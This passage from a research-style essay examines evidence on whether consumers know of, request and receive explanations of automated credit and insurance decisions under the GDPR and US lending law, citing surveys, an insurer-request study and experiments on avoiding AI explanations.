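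Many respondents may not have applied for credit recently, so the 16% also isn't the share of applicants who noticed. When Consumer Reports asked what people believed in general, 52% thought financial companies used AI to approve and reject loans. The share was 46% among Black respondents, 47% among Hispanic respondents and 54% among white respondents, so some of the people with most reason to worry about discrimination were less likely to think AI was involved.

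An applicant may not know which company turned her down. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know*, a research note by Kerry Thornhill, describes an Italian woman who applied through a portal for a loan sold by the post office company, Poste Italiane. The lender was Deutsche Bank. According to the bank, such applicants hear only the final outcome, from Poste, and see nothing of the credit analysis. In October 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000, partly because neither company's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of her data. The authority did not find that software had made the decision, and its ruling did not concern explanations. But a customer in her position could easily ask the wrong company for an explanation.

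### Knowing of the right

The only large survey to ask Europeans about automated decisions dates from 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect. Eurobarometer, the EU's public opinion survey, asked roughly 27,000 people whether they had heard of each of six rights. The fewest had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated.

| Right | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| To see the data a firm holds about you | 65% |
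| To correct wrong data | 61% |
| To object to direct marketing | 59% |
| To have data deleted | 57% |
| To move data to another provider | 50% |
| To have a say when decisions are automated | 41% |

Even the 41% figure probably overstates how many people know of their right on automated decisions. Respondents only had to recognise each right when the interviewer mentioned it, which is easier than remembering it after a refusal. In the same survey, 67% had heard of the GDPR but only 36% knew what it was. 31% said they had heard of all six rights, so about three-quarters of those who recognised the right on automated decisions recognised all six. Some of them may know the law well, but others may have just said yes each time.

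The question also covered only the right to have a say, which means giving one's view or contesting the decision. Someone could know of that right without knowing that she can ask for the reasons. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of Europeans about the right to an explanation, before or after the CJEU recognised it in 2025.

Newer surveys use broader questions. According to the Lisbon Council's *Awareness of Online Applicability of the Fundamental Rights*, 59% of people in the EU knew in 2025 that fundamental rights also apply online, and the share was falling. This suggests that Europeans have not become much better informed, but it is weak evidence about whether they know of a particular GDPR right.

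It is just as unclear whether Americans know their rights. Consumer Reports found that 57% of respondents thought current law did not adequately protect them from the risks of AI in finance, and 35% were unsure. But it told them that they had a right to know why a lender had denied them credit before asking whether AI called for more protection, so the survey didn't measure whether they already knew.

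The GDPR requires firms to mention automated decisions in their privacy notices, but this does little to inform people. The European Commission reported in 2019 that 60% of Europeans read such notices and only 13% read them fully. Customers also normally see the notice when they sign up, months or years before a decision gives them a reason to care about it.

### Asking

The 2019 survey also asked which rights people had used. *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a summary of the survey, reports that the two most used were the right to object to direct marketing (24%) and the right to see one's data (18%). At most 18% can therefore have used the right to have a say in automated decisions, and the true share may be far lower.

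Requests for an explanation are one kind of access request, but probably make up a small part of that 18%. Someone who downloads her photographs from a social network could reasonably say that she has used her right to see her data. Firms know how many people ask them to explain a decision, but they don't have to publish the number, and no data protection authority appears to publish how many complaints it receives about missing explanations. The lack of these figures is the largest gap in the evidence on Greene and colleagues' claim that few consumers use their right.

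The court cases and fines show that some people ask for explanations, but they don't show how many, because the customers involved tend to be unusually persistent or surprised by a refusal.

### What firms send back

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) describes how insurers responded when real customers asked how the price of their home insurance had been set. Between December 2018 and May 2021, volunteers wrote to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, one customer per insurer. The letter cited Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and said that either a formula or a description in words would do. The insurers didn't know that researchers would read their replies.

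Two insurers never answered. The others took between two hours and two and a half months to reply, and wrote between 45 and 661 words, not counting attachments. Three replies named no pricing factors, and 21 named at least one, most often the address. Only four explained how any factor affected the price, and none gave a complete account.

One of the most forthcoming replies, from Denmark, listed the exact discounts in the customer's price and explained that a higher risk of claims raised it. A more typical reply, from Sweden, named the customer's address, household size, age, years with the company and past claims. The company assured her that the price was meant to be fair but declined to reveal the formula, adding, "We have no obligation to disclose that information."

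Several insurers denied that the rule applied to them. A Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another said that an insurance officer made the final decision. A Polish company said its software had only a supporting role. A Danish company also denied using automated decisions but still explained its pricing, giving the example that customers in areas with few burglaries pay less. No company told a customer what change would have lowered her premium, so none of the replies contained a counterfactual explanation.

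Dexe and colleagues were confident of a violation by only three of the 26 insurers, all of which answered too late or not at all. Home insurance prices may not affect people significantly enough for the GDPR to require an explanation, in which case the insurers that answered gave more than they had to. Customers couldn't easily have checked whether they were entitled to an explanation, because the relevant GDPR article reads differently across languages. The researchers thought the Swedish, Polish and Finnish versions could cover more decisions than the English one.

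An ordinary customer might well do worse than these volunteers, who were mostly the researchers' colleagues and acquaintances and had a letter that cited the right paragraph. Two other Polish volunteers never managed to make a proper request, one because the contact form was limited and the other because the insurer had trouble identifying her policy. However, all the requests predate the CJEU's ruling, and an insurer that replied this way today about a decision the GDPR covers would be taking a greater risk.

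In an earlier study cited by Dexe and colleagues, Sørum and Presthus approached 15 consumer companies, and none explained an algorithm. For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) asked data protection authorities in 30 European countries what firms disclose, received answers from 21, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. The respondents thought firms should provide most of the kinds of information they were asked about, but reported that firms rarely or never did. Firms often cited trade secrets to block requests. The respondents mainly hear about disputes, so their impressions probably make firms look worse than the average firm is, but they agree with what the volunteers received.

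Nobody seems to have tracked how many customers who received an explanation then corrected a record, complained, or changed something and applied again. Complaining can be slow. The Italian applicant complained in January 2024 and waited until October 2026 for a decision.

### What people say they want

In surveys, most consumers say they want explanations. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 2,304 American consumers in August and September 2026 for *Giving AI Credit*, a report produced with the payments company Thredd. In a typical result, 79% said it was very important or essential that an AI agent explain in plain language why it had chosen a particular offer or action (PYMNTS, *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves*, 4 December 2026).

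But this question concerned software that shops for credit on the consumer's behalf, not a lender's refusal. Respondents also rated explanations without having to give anything up for them, and few people would call a plain explanation unimportant. A Consumer Reports question about AI agents that make financial decisions suggests that people value explanations, but that many value a remedy more. From a list of things that might make them more comfortable with such agents, only 38% chose a clear explanation. It came seventh, behind options such as being able to reach a human (47%), getting their money back after a mistake (44%) and undoing the agent's action (43%).

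An August 2023 survey for Mastercard covered 7,600 consumers in seven countries. According to EMARKETER's *Customers don’t understand what factors into banks’ lending decisions*, fewer than a third of borrowers knew what goes into a lending decision, and 90% wanted more insight into and control over the personal information lenders use. Mastercard sells services that let consumers share their bank data with lenders, so it has an interest in the 90% figure. The question also asked about insight and control together, so someone who cared only about control could have agreed.

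Consumer Reports came closest to the situation of a refused applicant by asking people to imagine that a lender had denied them a loan and to choose everything they would want in the explanation. They answered once for a decision made with AI and once for one made by people alone.

| Information wanted | Decision made with AI | Decision made by people |
|---|---|---|
| All the factors and how much each mattered | 63% | 61% |
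| A more specific reason, such as "three late payments" | 49% | 50% |
| What to do differently next time | 48% | 50% |
| Why each factor counts as a risk | 43% | 39% |
| The specific data or rules used | 42% | 39% |
| A basic reason, such as too much debt | 35% | 37% |
| Only the decision | 5% | 6% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so people want to know why a lender refused them whether or not it used AI. This supports the American approach of requiring reasons for any refusal. The most popular choice is close to a full list of feature attributions, but people answering a survey don't have to read such a list. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, extra detail made participants worse at judging decisions overall.

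### What people do when an explanation is available

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied choices with real consequences. In the main experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They read about two real unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated a higher risk. They then decided whether the lender should approve $10,000 loans for both or follow the AI and approve only one. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025) describes a plan to recruit 2,500 people and let randomly selected responses determine what the lender did.

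Half the participants were meant to have no stake in whether the loan was repaid. They received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the rest could earn $1.00 if it was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's risk estimate and whether to see an explanation of it. About 80% chose to see the estimate, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

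Chan tested whether people avoided explanations to spare themselves an uncomfortable choice. An explanation might reveal that the AI had rated a borrower as riskier because of race or gender, and a participant who knew this would have to either give up some of the expected bonus or knowingly profit from discrimination. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the risk estimate, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to cover only financial factors.

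Participants had reason to expect discomfort. Those who learned that race and gender had raised the risk estimate were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Chan also let people pay a cent for every dollar they deducted from another participant's bonus. These people punished participants who had accepted a biased recommendation for profit, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether it was biased.

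A second experiment tested whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. They saw that an AI had rated the loan high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment, and stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

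With this information, participants would pay 25.6% less for the explanation, though it should have been worth more to them. If the gap had caused the high-risk rating, they could now discount the rating, and if something else had caused it, the rating still deserved attention. The amount they would pay rose, by 23.7%, only when the instructions walked them through this reasoning.

The participants were making decisions about other people, so these results don't show that refused applicants would turn down an explanation. An applicant has no bonus to protect and nobody to feel guilty about. The main experiment is better evidence about a lender's staff, who may prefer not to learn why their software refuses certain people. Rewarding loan officers for repayment could strengthen that preference.

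The second experiment is more relevant to applicants because they hold private information too. Aisha, the mortgage applicant in Huang and Grote's example, could find the bank's mistake only by combining its reason with what she knew about her own debts. Chan's participants often failed to foresee the value of combining information this way, so someone like Aisha might not ask for the reason, even though she would gain more from it than most applicants.

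*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) suggests that three kinds of motive affect whether people look for an explanation: whether it would help them do something (instrumental), how it would make them feel (hedonic), and whether it would help them understand (cognitive). A refused applicant could lack all three if she doubts that the lender will change its decision, dreads reading a list of her failings, and assumes that she already knows the reason. The paper doesn't measure these motives among borrowers, but its theory explains how people can sincerely say in a survey that they want explanations and still never request one.

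### How consumers heard about the new credit right

The credit right that began on 20 November 2026 depends partly on publicity. *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, from the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, is a guide to the new law for ordinary borrowers. In the guide's short description, the association promises to explain borrowers' new rights and mentions instalment loans, buy-now-pay-later and small loans, but not automated decisions. This is a sensible way to attract readers, since far more people use these loans than wonder how a lender assessed them. However, someone looking for help with an automated refusal might not realise that the guide is for them.

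The French news site La Pause Info was more direct. *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026), published two days after the right took effect, told readers they could ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person re-examine the refusal. It advised them to keep the refusal message and write to the lender to ask whether it had used automated processing. It also warned that a review does not guarantee a loan.

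The article describes another duty that may matter more than publicity. A lender that refuses an application after an automated assessment must tell the applicant that the assessment was automated, that she can ask for human intervention, and how to contest the decision. She then learns about the software and her rights when she is most likely to care, though she still has to ask for the explanation. It is too early for figures on how many people have asked, or on whether lenders put the information at the top of the refusal or in small print at the bottom.

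### Does low demand explain the short supply?

Customers can't be expected to ask about a decision if they don't know that software made it or that they have a right to ask. Those who do ask and get a page about fairness and trade secrets may not bother again. A firm that receives five requests a year has little reason to build software to answer them, and can fairly say that customers aren't interested. Low demand and poor explanations can therefore sustain each other, and surveys of awareness can't show which came first.

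The customers who asked insurers for explanations knew of the right and cited it, yet most received a list of factors at best. Ignorance of the right can explain why few people ask, but not why those who do ask get poor answers. Greene and colleagues' suspicion about awareness is therefore probably right, though the figures behind it are old and indirect, and better awareness alone would not have got those customers much more.

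American lending is the best evidence that consumers can get explanations without asking for them. Lenders there routinely send reasons to refused applicants, most of whom have presumably never heard of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law lets lenders tell applicants that they can request reasons instead of including them, but lenders have to write to applicants either way, so they save little by leaving the reasons out and may have to write twice. European lenders now face a similar choice, because they must notify refused applicants about automated processing. Some may decide that adding the main reasons is cheaper than handling individual requests.

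Platforms in the EU show the same effect on a much larger scale. They issued hundreds of millions of statements of reasons in a few months, which they would not have done if users had to ask first.

With automatic notices, consumers don't need to know they have a right to an explanation or request one. But a lender that writes to everyone has an incentive to use short standard phrases, and a customer who wants her exact debt ratio still has to ask for it. People can also ignore notices, as they do privacy statements, although a letter about a loan they have just been refused is more likely to hold their attention. The most practical arrangement may be to send every refused applicant the main reasons and the data behind them, and give longer answers to those who write back. Lenders could then count the replies to get the first direct measure of how many customers want to know more.
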